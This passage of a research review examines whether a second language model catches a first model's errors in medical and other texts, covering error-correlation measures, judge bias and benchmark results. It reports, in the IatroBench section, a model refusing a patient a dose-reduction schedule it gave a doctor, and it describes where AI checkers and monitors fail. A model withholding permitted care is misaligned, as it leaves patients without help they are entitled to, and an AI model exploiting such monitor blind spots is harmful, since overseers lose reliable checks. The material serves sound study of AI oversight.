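| GPT-5.4, with request | 32.3% | 28.6% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4, text only | 32.1% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text only | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.3% |
| Claude, fresh-context review, text only | 28.6% | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| Claude, same session | 27.1% | 26.2% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, text only | 27.0% | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with request | 26.8% | 30.6% | 24.9% |
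| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with request | 24.0% | 35.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude, new session, with request | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.8% |
| Claude, second pass in same session | 21.7% | 21.0% | 22.7% |

In a single review, the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, found slightly less than 40% of the planted errors, while fresh-context review found 27%. More than two thirds of GPT-5.4's flags matched no planted error. The two did not differ significantly in F1, but with only 30 texts, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Only the second pass in the same session differed significantly from fresh-context review, and it was worse.

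Weak outside checkers gave no advantage over self-review. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own text in the same session, even though Gemini had the independence that cross-verification is supposed to provide.

A second model looks more useful when the clinic can run two reviews. In the first run, fresh-context review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4, working from the text only, found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 of the 150 (56.7%). Two fresh-context reviews together found 64 (42.7%). The 14-point difference was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0 points).

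But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 texts with complete data, they found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gap of 4.1 percentage points that could be due to chance. The clinic might do just as well by running its strongest checker twice. The mixed pair's 56.7% came from the first run and was the highest in a range that went down to 44.7%, because fresh-context review found 56 errors in that run but only 37 and 29 in the next two. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer in the first run raised the share of errors found only to 58.0%.

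Some kinds of error were much easier to find than others. The table gives recall for each type, with the outside models seeing the original request:

| Planted error | Fresh-context review | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 48% | 35% | 48% | 58% |
| Internal contradiction | 37% | 33% | 38% | 53% |
| Problem in real use | 13% | 9% | 9% | 26% |
| Gap in error recovery | 19% | 7% | 16% | 34% |
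| Missing content | 19% | 17% | 14% | 21% |

GPT-5.4 had the best result in every row but found only about a fifth of the omissions. A clinic worried about omitted referrals therefore needs the separate check against a list of required items.

Which reviewer did better also depended on the type of text. On code, fresh-context review had an F1 of 40.7% and GPT-5.4 had 37.2%. On tutorials, fresh-context review had 24.5% and GPT-5.4 had 42.1%, and all six outside conditions beat all four that used Claude. Song suggests that Claude understands the patterns in its own code, while a different model brings different expectations to prose. For code, the results give some support to a narrower explanation, that Claude scored higher because it raised fewer false alarms, even though it found slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.4. A treatment plan is more like a tutorial than like code, which would favour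 an outside checker, but each category contained only ten texts.

In a smaller test, Song had models check analyses of 12 news articles containing 43 known errors. Over three reviews per article, GPT-5.4 found 76.7% of the errors and fresh-context review found 55.8%. But at most 16% of any reviewer's flags were correct, so an editor would have had to read at least six flags for each real error.

The experiment's main weakness is that it can't separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a stronger one. GPT-5.4 came from another developer and was also the most capable outside reviewer, judging by how its maker positioned it, and Song tested only one model at each level of capability. Language may also have distorted the comparison. All the texts were in Korean, but 20 of the 30 fresh-context reviews in the first run were in English. The matching program compared keywords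 with Korean descriptions, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. It could also count a match when a reviewer named the right line but didn't identify the error, and Song did not check the matches by hand.

Song also reanalysed older results from another error-detection benchmark, where the mixed pair found only 0.5 points more errors than two same-model reviews (confidence interval −1.2 to 2.2). The older data come from different models and tasks, and they neither confirm nor refute the main result.

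### False alarms from gaps in knowledge

Song's outside reviewers sometimes said that real features or tools did not exist. The keyword count attributed 187 false alarms, about 9% of the total, to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and most of these were errors of this kind. Severity labels did little to separate correct findings from false alarms. The outside reviewers marked 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 55% of their false alarms, so reading only the flags with those labels would have raised precision from about 28% to 33%.

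False alarms are more common with recent material. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests checkers that look for invented references in scientific papers. GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on references newer than its training data. The most aggressive checkers in the test catch at least 87% of invented references, but if about 2% of references are invented, fewer than one in 35 of their flags is correct. If a medical checker raised false alarms about new drugs this often, clinicians would soon stop reading its flags.

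A checking model can still misjudge references when it looks them up. With five tool calls, GPT-5.1 found more invented references than a dedicated citation program, but it wrongly flagged real ones at about nine times the rate. Databases also take time to add new papers, so a search for a real but recent paper may return nothing.

A simple rule can prevent some of these false alarms. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by language models, allows the verdict "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement that contradicts the claim. If the evidence doesn't mention the subject, the verdict must be "insufficient". Without this rule, the checker tends to treat a missing mention as a contradiction. The rule would prevent it from reporting a new drug as an error merely because a guideline doesn't mention it.

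Gaps in knowledge also cause missed errors. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that fact-checking performance fell significantly on claims made after a model's training data ended. In one of the paper's examples, though, Llama-3.1-70B accepted detoxification claims about diatomaceous earth, a powder sold as a health product, despite already recognising that scientific evidence for them was lacking. It accepted them because people generally believe that the powder aids mineral absorption.

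### Giving the checker evidence

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared checkers working from memory with checkers that could consult sources. They asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 political claims on the six-point scale of the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. They scored the models using macro F1, which gives each of the six ratings equal weight.

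Answering from memory, standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3, and step-by-step reasoning added little. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and the smaller GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but Google's Gemini models scored slightly lower with search. They almost never cited a web page, so they may have made little use of the search tool. Giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles raised the best score to 0.90.

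That last result is less impressive than it looks, because each summary included PolitiFact's verdict. The retrieval system placed the right summary among the first six in 98% of cases, so the models mostly had to recognise the relevant article and copy its rating. Web search had a similar advantage, since the GPT models linked to the original PolitiFact article in nearly half of their answers. The experiment shows that a model can apply an authoritative answer it has found, but not that it can weigh raw evidence.

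The clinic has an authoritative answer for the ibuprofen, but perhaps not for the referral. The models in this study are also old, and newer ones probably retain more facts from training. But no model's training data includes a drug warning issued after it was trained, so retrieval will remain necessary.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found a similar gap when a small Llama model answered questions about scientists. A checker with the scientists' full profiles had an AUROC of 0.987, while SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated samples, reached about 0.59 at best. According to the paper, the comparison is unequal because only the checker had access to the facts. A clinic can give a checker the same advantage, since it already has the patient's record and can obtain the drug labels.

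Telling a model to verify the evidence it is given can make its answers worse. In *FutureBench* (2026), models answered questions after reading a passage that was either true or false. When told to verify the passage, they sometimes replaced a correct answer with the passage's claim if it was false, and withheld an answer they had previously got right if it was true. Both failures occurred on 195 of the 877 questions that OpenAI's o4-mini had answered correctly before the instruction, whichever passage it read, and on 186 of 958 for GPT-5.1. A clinic should therefore choose the checker's sources itself rather than rely on the checker to recognise a bad one.

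Experts judge factual claims more reliably when they have evidence to review. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), specialists with doctorate-level knowledge labeled claims in long research reports written by language models. Working without assistance, they correctly labeled only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers. Under a revised procedure, a checker that disagreed with the current label had to submit evidence, and an expert decided whether to change the label. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden set reached 90.9%.

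## Does a second model make medical recommendations safer?

Doctors can agree in advance on what a good plan for a given patient should include, so researchers can count what a plan leaves out as well as what it gets wrong. This makes medicine the best field for measuring whether a second model improves a recommendation. Clinics need both counts because even the strongest reviewer in Song's experiment found only about a fifth of the planted omissions.

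### How NOHARM scores a treatment plan

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built the most detailed test of this kind and substantially revised it in 2026. NOHARM uses 100 real cases, ten from each of ten specialties, in which a primary care doctor at Stanford Health Care wrote to a specialist for advice. Physicians changed details such as ages and laboratory values to protect the patients' identities. For each case, specialists also chose ten changes that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. The resulting 1,000 variants test whether a model's advice stays the same.

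To build the answer key, the researchers asked eight language models to suggest good and bad actions for every case. They merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. Ratings from 4 to 6 mean the benefit is uncertain, so neither recommending the action nor leaving it out counts as harmful.

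The further a rating is from 5, the worse the error. Ratings of 1 and 9 mean severe harm, 2 and 8 moderate harm, and 3 and 7 mild harm. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. If two of them gave ibuprofen a 1 and the third gave it a 2, recommending it would count as a moderate error.

The main score is an F1, but here precision and recall describe the plan, not a checker's flags. If $A$ is the set of appropriate actions for a case, recall is

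$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} w_i c_i}{\sum_{i \in A} w_i},$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the plan covers action $i$, 0.5 if it covers it partly and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w_i$ is 1, 8 or 24 for mild, moderate or severe harm. Precision is the weighted share of the plan's recommendations that the physicians rated appropriate, among those that match an action in the key.

Suppose the key for the woman's knee has three appropriate actions, with weights in parentheses: telling her to seek urgent care if the knee becomes hot and she has a fever (24), a painkiller that is safe for her kidneys, such as paracetamol (8), and a referral (1). Suppose all three physicians also gave ibuprofen a rating of 1, which gives it a weight of 24 as an inappropriate action. A plan with the fever warning and ibuprofen then has a recall of 24/33, a precision of 24/48 and an F1 of 59%. Replacing the ibuprofen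 with paracetamol raises the F1 to 98%, and including the referral adds the last two points. The score is therefore a good measure of danger but changes little when a plan leaves out something minor.

### How often a plan could do severe harm

The revised benchmark covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. Each system made at least one error that could cause severe harm in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases. Every system was safer than a plan that recommended nothing, which would have had such an error in 37% of cases. The clinical tools generally did better than the general-purpose models. Wu and colleagues warn against reading these figures as the share of real patients who would be harmed, because the figures depend on the chosen cases and the answer key.

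Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, partly because the answer key lists more actions that are dangerous to omit than to take. In the first version of the study, omissions made up 76.6% of severe errors, compared with an expected 63.9% for a program that picked actions at random. The grader also often scored an omission when a plan implied an action without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told.

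### Self-review, chains and ensembles

Wu and colleagues also tested whether teams of models write safer plans. They compared self-review, in which a model revised its own plan, with serial chains and with ensembles, which merged drafts written in parallel. The teams used leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each later model received everything the earlier ones had read and written.

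Some teams of models did worse than the best single model. The gains depended on a strong final reviewer, so a clinic with one strong model and one weak one should have the strong one review last.

Teams that combined models from different companies did better than self-review. With the same final reviewer and team size, reviewing a different model's plan beat self-review by 2.6 percentage points on average. This comparison isolates the effect of using a different model better than Song's did, because the reviewer stays the same. But the first plan also changes, so part of the gain may come from the other model sometimes writing a better one. The choice of final model mattered more than whether it reviewed its own work or another model's.

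The first version of the study reported a larger benefit, with three-model teams scoring 8.0 points higher on safety than single models. But that figure came from comparing the five best teams, chosen from well over a hundred, with the five best of only 31 single models. With so many more teams to choose from, the best five would probably look better even if teamwork added nothing. The 2.6-point figure is a more realistic estimate of what a clinic gains by replacing self-review with cross-verification.

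### Councils of models in ophthalmology

Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, tested 12 models on 100 written cases about eye disease. They grouped the models into three councils of four, one with flagship models, one with faster and cheaper models, and one with open-source models. Each model first wrote a diagnosis, four alternative diagnoses and five next steps. All four then ranked the anonymised answers, and one of them, the chair, used the answers and rankings to write the council's final answer. Claude Opus 4.6 compared every answer with a reference written by eye specialists and judged whether following the model's or council's answer could harm the patient.

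| Council | Measure | Average member | Council | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | Correct diagnosis | 90.8% | 95% | 95% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Flagship | Potential harm | 22.5% | 10% | 7% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| Fast | Correct diagnosis | 86.5% | 96% | 95% (GPT-5.2) |
| Fast | Potential harm | 31.8% | 16% | 9% (GPT-5.2) |
| Open-source | Correct diagnosis | 83.2% | 91% | 92% (Kimi K2) |
| Open-source | Potential harm | 38.5% | 22% | 28% (Kimi K2) |

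The councils made fewer wrong diagnoses than their average member and had roughly half the rate of potential harm. But a clinic would not pick one of the four models at random, so the councils also need to be compared with their best member, which is a harder test. GPT-5.2 was significantly safer than the fast council it belonged to. In eight cases its own plan was safe and the council's was harmful, and the reverse happened once. Claude rated the open-source council safer than its best member, but when OpenAI's o4-mini judged the same answers, none of the three councils was safer than its best member.

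A council is therefore most useful to a clinic that doesn't know which model is best for its patients, or can't use that model. The study didn't test a council of four copies of one model, so it can't separate the benefit of using different models from the benefit of writing and reviewing four answers.

Deliberation reduced harmful recommendations more than harmful omissions. Based on the shares that Misaghi and colleagues report, about 17% of the individual plans contained a harmful recommendation, compared with 6% of the council plans, a drop of almost two thirds. Harmful omissions fell from about 24% to 13%, a drop of slightly less than half. The researchers suggest that a council keeps what its members agree on and discards relevant points that only one member raised. The format may also have contributed, because every plan had five steps, so the chair could add one only by dropping or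 merging another.

### Why a checker misses omissions

Checking the knee plan claim by claim can catch the ibuprofen but not the missing referral, because no sentence in the plan mentions a specialist. Wu and colleagues describe a similar danger for the reader, to whom "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive."

The checker therefore needs its own list of expected actions. It should write the list from the request and the patient's record before it reads the plan, because a plan that looks finished can influence its idea of what is necessary. Then it compares the two. For the woman with the sore knee, the result might look like this:

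| Expected action | Reason | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a painkiller that is safe with kidney disease | Her record and the drug label | No, it recommends ibuprofen |
| Ask whether the knee locks or gives way | Pain began after training | No |
| Refer her to a specialist if it does | Clinical guideline | No |
| Tell her to seek urgent care for a hot knee with fever | Possible joint infection | Yes |

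The list lets the clinician act on the missing referral. Nobody has asked the woman whether her knee locks, and the clinician can find out whether she needs the referral by asking that one question. If the guideline didn't mention referral, the third row might not appear, and the clinic would have to rely on the counterfactual test.

The checker could list too many missing actions, including every test that might conceivably help. In the first version of NOHARM, systems that covered more of the necessary actions also tended to recommend more actions of uncertain benefit (the correlation between coverage and restraint was −0.69). Safety was highest at a moderate level of restraint. A clinic could have the checker rate each missing action on NOHARM's scale and report only those rated 8 or 9, but it would first have to test whether the checker's ratings match those of its doctors.

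Models sometimes leave out advice they are able to give. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) presented models with the same clinical problems both as a patient's question and as a doctor's request for advice. In one problem, a patient has taken the sedative alprazolam for three years, has ten days of pills left and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 warned the patient about this and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription, but in all five attempts it refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose. When a psychiatrist asked, it gave a schedule all five times.

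Gringras had listed the critical actions for each problem and marked those that a model's safety training might discourage. Across five models, answers to patients covered 68.9% of the marked actions and answers to doctors covered 82.0%. Coverage of the other actions was almost equal, at 71.2% for patients and 72.9% for doctors. The problems were designed to bring caution into conflict with good care, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary consultations. Besides who was asking, the two versions also differed in wording and some clinical details.

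A checker with similar safety training might leave the same action off its list. The clinic could reduce this risk by asking for the list as one clinician consulting another instead of forwarding the patient's message. Gringras tested only models that give advice, so applying the findings to checkers is a guess.

Adding more checkers doesn't help much if none of them has a list to check answers against. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five small models score answers to 2,849 medical questions for seven kinds of harm, including factual errors, loss of privacy and unnecessary costs. Each model was given only the question and the answer. An answer was flagged as critical if the median of the five scores reached 0.4 out of 1 for any kind of harm. The models flagged 13.4% of answers to American medical exam questions, 9.0% of answers to Indian ones and 2.9% of answers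 about biomedical research.

These percentages measure how often the jury flagged answers, not how often the answers were dangerous. The jurors scored very differently. Gemma 3 scored social harm at about twice the jury's average, while Qwen 2.5 Coder scored informational harm, which includes incomplete advice, at 0.4 times the average. Taking the median prevents one unusually high score from deciding the result, but it also means that an answer isn't flagged if only one juror detects a missing test. One of the five jurors, Ministral-14B, had also written all the answers, which could have made its scores too lenient if models favour their own work.

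When a model finds a missing action, someone still has to add it to the plan. In the revised NOHARM study, 101 doctors wrote treatment plans, some of them with GPT-5.4 as an assistant. Assistance improved the plans, but the doctors often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors or GPT-5.4 did. This is a reason for the clinic to show the clinician each missing action separately and ask for a decision on it, instead of including the list in a long review.

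### Can a language model grade these results?

In NOHARM, Gemini 3 Flash identified the actions in each plan and matched them to the answer key, and Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected the matches. A language model used as a grader may miss the same things as the models it grades, or give higher scores to answers written in its own style.

Wu and colleagues answer the objection by comparing the grader with three physicians on 1,410 judgments about individual actions. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The grader's κ with the physicians averaged 0.804, or 0.816 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected the matches instead, and the physicians' κ with one another was 0.784. Claude and Gemini graders still gave OpenAI's models the highest ratings, so a grader's preference for models from its own company can't explain their lead.

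This is convincing evidence that the grader can tell whether a plan includes an action on the list, but not that the list is complete. Eight language models suggested the possible actions, so the list could be missing an action that all eight overlooked, although specialists reviewed the recommended actions for every case and often amended them.

*IatroBench* shows that a grader can agree with doctors and still miss omissions. Its main judge, also Gemini 3 Flash, scored the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. It agreed with one physician (κ = 0.571) about as well as two physicians agreed with each other (κ = 0.578). But in a separate evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 went through the list of critical actions one by one and found harmful omissions in 551 responses. The main judge had given 477 of these (86.6%) a score of zero.

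The physicians used the same scoring instructions as the judge, and Gringras concludes that the instructions caused the blind spot. Under those instructions, any response that offered the patient a workable way forward scored zero, so a response could miss critical actions and still look harmless. A better model with the same instructions would have the same problem. It isn't certain that Claude's stricter scores were right, though. Only seven of the responses the physicians graded also had scores from Claude, and Anthropic's models scored omissions more harshly than Google's even under identical instructions.

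NOHARM's grader is less exposed to this problem because it works from an itemised list. The ophthalmology judges had to work out the necessary steps from a written explanation of each case. They agreed closely on whether a diagnosis was correct (κ of 0.856), less on whether a plan was harmful (0.599), and much less on whether it was complete (0.351). If a clinic wants to know how many omissions its checker catches, its doctors should list the necessary actions before grading starts.

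## How often do two models share the same mistake?

A checker may approve a plan because the plan is sound or because both models accepted the same false claim, so the value of its approval depends on how often the two models make the same mistake.

Overall agreement between two models is a poor guide to how often they share the same mistake. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of questions. Accurate models therefore agree often even if they share no weaknesses, so a clinic needs to look at their errors separately from their correct answers.

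### The false-agreement rate

Suppose two models judge the same set of false claims. Let $E_1$ be 1 when the first model accepts a claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define $E_2$ the same way for the second model. The models accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the claims, respectively. The false-agreement rate, FA, is the share that both accept, which is the average of $E_1E_2$.

The covariance of the two errors is $\text{FA} - p_1p_2$, and the standard deviation of each is $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$. The error correlation $\rho$ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. Rearranging gives the formula that Gorbett and colleagues use:

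$$\text{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. FA can't exceed $\min(p_1, p_2)$, because two models can't jointly accept more false claims than the better one accepts alone. The share of the better model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing is

$$1 - \frac{\text{FA}}{\min(p_1, p_2)}.$$

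For the two models that accept 10% and 5% of false claims, the chance term is $0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.5\%$. The standard deviations are 0.300 and 0.218, so a correlation of 0.3 adds $0.3 \times 0.300 \times 0.218$, or about 2.0 percentage points.

| Error correlation | Both accept | Better model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5.0% | 0% |

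The correlation can't reach 1 in this example because the models make different numbers of errors.

A clinic could easily overestimate how many errors its checker will catch. Suppose the generator is the model that accepts 5% of false claims and the checker is the one that accepts 10%. In a test on randomly chosen false claims, the checker would reject 90%. In use, however, it checks the false claims that the generator has already accepted, and with a correlation of 0.3 it would reject only about half of them. A correlation of that size is realistic. In the first run of Song's experiment, 65 of the 150 planted errors were missed by both fresh-context review and GPT-5.4, compared with 54 expected by chance, which gives a correlation of about 0.31.

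### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors across more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on multiple-choice tests. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

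Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A clinic that used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing.

Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predict shared errors. On HELM, models from the same company gave identical wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, while the rate was 13 to 14 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, the rate was about 7 points higher for models from the same company, 8 for models with the same base architecture and 5 when both models were one standard deviation more accurate. More accurate models still make fewer errors, so a pair of them may agree on fewer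 wrong answers overall, even though they share a larger proportion of their errors.

Random choice is a weak baseline for these comparisons because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used a stricter baseline that accounts for how often each model picks each letter when it is wrong. On 46 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 shared its wrong answer with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10 of the 15 questions both got wrong (67%), with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14 (71%), and with Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12 (50%). The baseline predicted that they would share 27% to 38% of these wrong answers. The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

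Models also share errors in forecasts, where there are no answer options to choose from. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong, but the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, who face surprises too.

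Shared errors also distort grading. Kim and colleagues had one model judge others by using its own answers as the answer key. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. They underrated more accurate models, which lost credit for correct answers to questions the judge had got wrong. A clinic that upgrades its generator but keeps an old checker could therefore see more objections to good advice.

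### Measuring similarity with CAPA

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more refined measure of similarity called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which uses the probability that each model gives to every answer option. (This is a different Goel from the one behind Amazon's sentence-by-sentence method.)

Suppose two models give option $o$ the probabilities $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$. If each model draws an answer at random from its own probabilities, the chance that the two answers match is $\sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$. The average of this over all questions is the observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. When every question has $k$ options, and the models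 give the correct one average probabilities of $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$,

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}, \qquad \text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

For example, if both models give the correct answer an average probability of 0.8 on four-option questions, the expected agreement is $0.64 + 0.04/3$, or about 0.65. An observed agreement of 0.75 then gives a CAPA of about 0.28. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they agree completely.

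Nine models acted as judges, marking 39 models' free-text answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its score, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because weak models are usually less similar to a strong judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have a reliable key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

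Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. If the trend continues, generators will make fewer mistakes, but checkers of similar strength will tend to miss a larger share of them.

### Are the questions simply hard?

Two models can fail on the same questions just because those questions are difficult. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that Kim's and Goel's teams didn't allow for this. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the Kim study.

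The researchers borrowed a model from educational testing in which the chance that model $j$ gets item $i$ right is

$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i).$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ converts the total into a probability. Ability and difficulty can't explain the correlation that remains after this adjustment. On the HELM data, most of the excess correlations shrank, and some became slightly negative. On the Hugging Face data, some excess correlation remained, and it seemed to depend on who had built the models.

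This doesn't prove that the HELM models err independently, because the difficulty estimates come from the same models' answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, those models no longer looked correlated. Without other models for comparison, a question that every OpenAI model gets wrong looks hard. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies.

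What the clinic should do depends on whether both models accepted the ibuprofen because they are alike or because the question was hard, though the reason makes no difference to the patient. A model from another company might correct an error that comes from one company's training, but when a question is hard for every model, the clinic needs better evidence or a doctor.

### Does a checker from another family help?

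A common precaution is to choose a checker from a different model family, one that another developer built and trained separately. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J), with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Both models in a pair judged the same claims, which came from five datasets covering simple facts, popular misconceptions, yes-or-no questions about a passage, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a film review is positive. Not every model could be used on every dataset, which left 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset.

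For the family comparison, the researchers used two kinds of probe to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the model's average activity on true claims and on false ones. A logistic probe is a standard classifier trained on the same activity.

| Probe | Model pair | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
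| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation with both probes, but false agreement fell slightly with one probe and rose slightly with the other. This is partly because two of the five families had only one model each. Those two models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average.

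The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with the three larger families, whose same-family and mixed pairs were about equally accurate. With mass-mean probes, moving from same-family to mixed pairs lowered the correlation term in the formula from 4.9% to 3.8% and raised the chance term from 4.9% to 5.1%, so false agreement still fell by only about one percentage point. With logistic probes, false agreement was 8.4% for both kinds of pair. Chance overlap makes up about half of false agreement, and using a model from a different family does not reduce that overlap unless the new model is also more accurate.

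Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. On average, the second model exposed only about two fifths of the better model's errors. A clinic would do better to test the pair it plans to use than to rely on who developed the models.

These results may not fully apply to a clinic. The family figures come from probes, which a clinic usually can't run on commercial models, and the figures may not hold for written verdicts. The models also judged prepared claims, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may correlate more when one model checks another's text.

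Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested written verdicts in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* In their system, two roles quote evidence for or against a claim, an auditor model judges each quotation, and a program derives the verdict or abstains. They ran it on 300 real-world claims with fixed evidence. Using an auditor from another model family did not make the verdicts correct more often or more independent of a single judge's verdicts. When the system did not abstain, 77% to 81% of its verdicts were correct, depending on the combination of models.

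### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires someone to label the claims as true or false. Gorbett and colleagues detect some of it without labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and ask both models about each claim separately. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, even if nobody knows which one it is. The rate at which this happens is a lower bound on false agreement.

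The paper's example pairs the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 with the claim that it is larger. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim. An evaluator can detect these double contradictions without an answer key, so they give a lower bound of 6% on false agreement. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the verdicts don't prove that both models are wrong.

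The hardest errors to find are the consistent ones. If both models accept that ibuprofen is safe for the woman with kidney disease and reject that it is unsafe, neither contradicts itself. Two correct models would give the same verdicts on a drug that really is safe. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled verdicts can't give a higher lower bound without further assumptions, because reversing which claim is true would turn a shared success into a shared error without changing any verdict.

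The method works best on models that answer opposite claims inconsistently. After the researchers adjusted the models' written verdicts for a tendency to answer yes, the lower bound accounted for 30% to 78% of false agreements, depending on the dataset. For probes, the range was 5% to 77%. A checker that has learned to answer opposite claims consistently could have a lower bound near zero and still share many errors with the generator.

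The hidden errors can be common. Of the claims accepted in both models' adjusted verdicts, 8% to 37% were false on three of the datasets, while the lower bound on that share was only 2% to 11%. On the simple factual statements, less than 3% were false.

A clinic could use the method on medical claims, but each pair must contain exactly one true claim, as with "Ibuprofen is safe for this patient" and "Ibuprofen is not safe for this patient." The pair "She should take ibuprofen" and "She should take naproxen" would not work, because both claims could be wrong.

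The lower bound shows that shared errors exist but doesn't identify which other approvals to distrust. To find these, Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both models accepted by how close either probe came to rejecting them. Reviewing the most doubtful 10% raised the share of false claims found from 10% in a random sample to 23%. Combining the two models' activity was no better than using the better model alone. The best ranking came from probes trained simply to tell true claims from false ones, which suggests that improving one checker may be more useful than studying how two agree.

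### Why mixed teams can still help

These results seem to conflict with studies in which using a different model as the checker helped. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the checker came from another model family. In the NOHARM study, reviewing a different model's plan beat self-review by 2.6 points.

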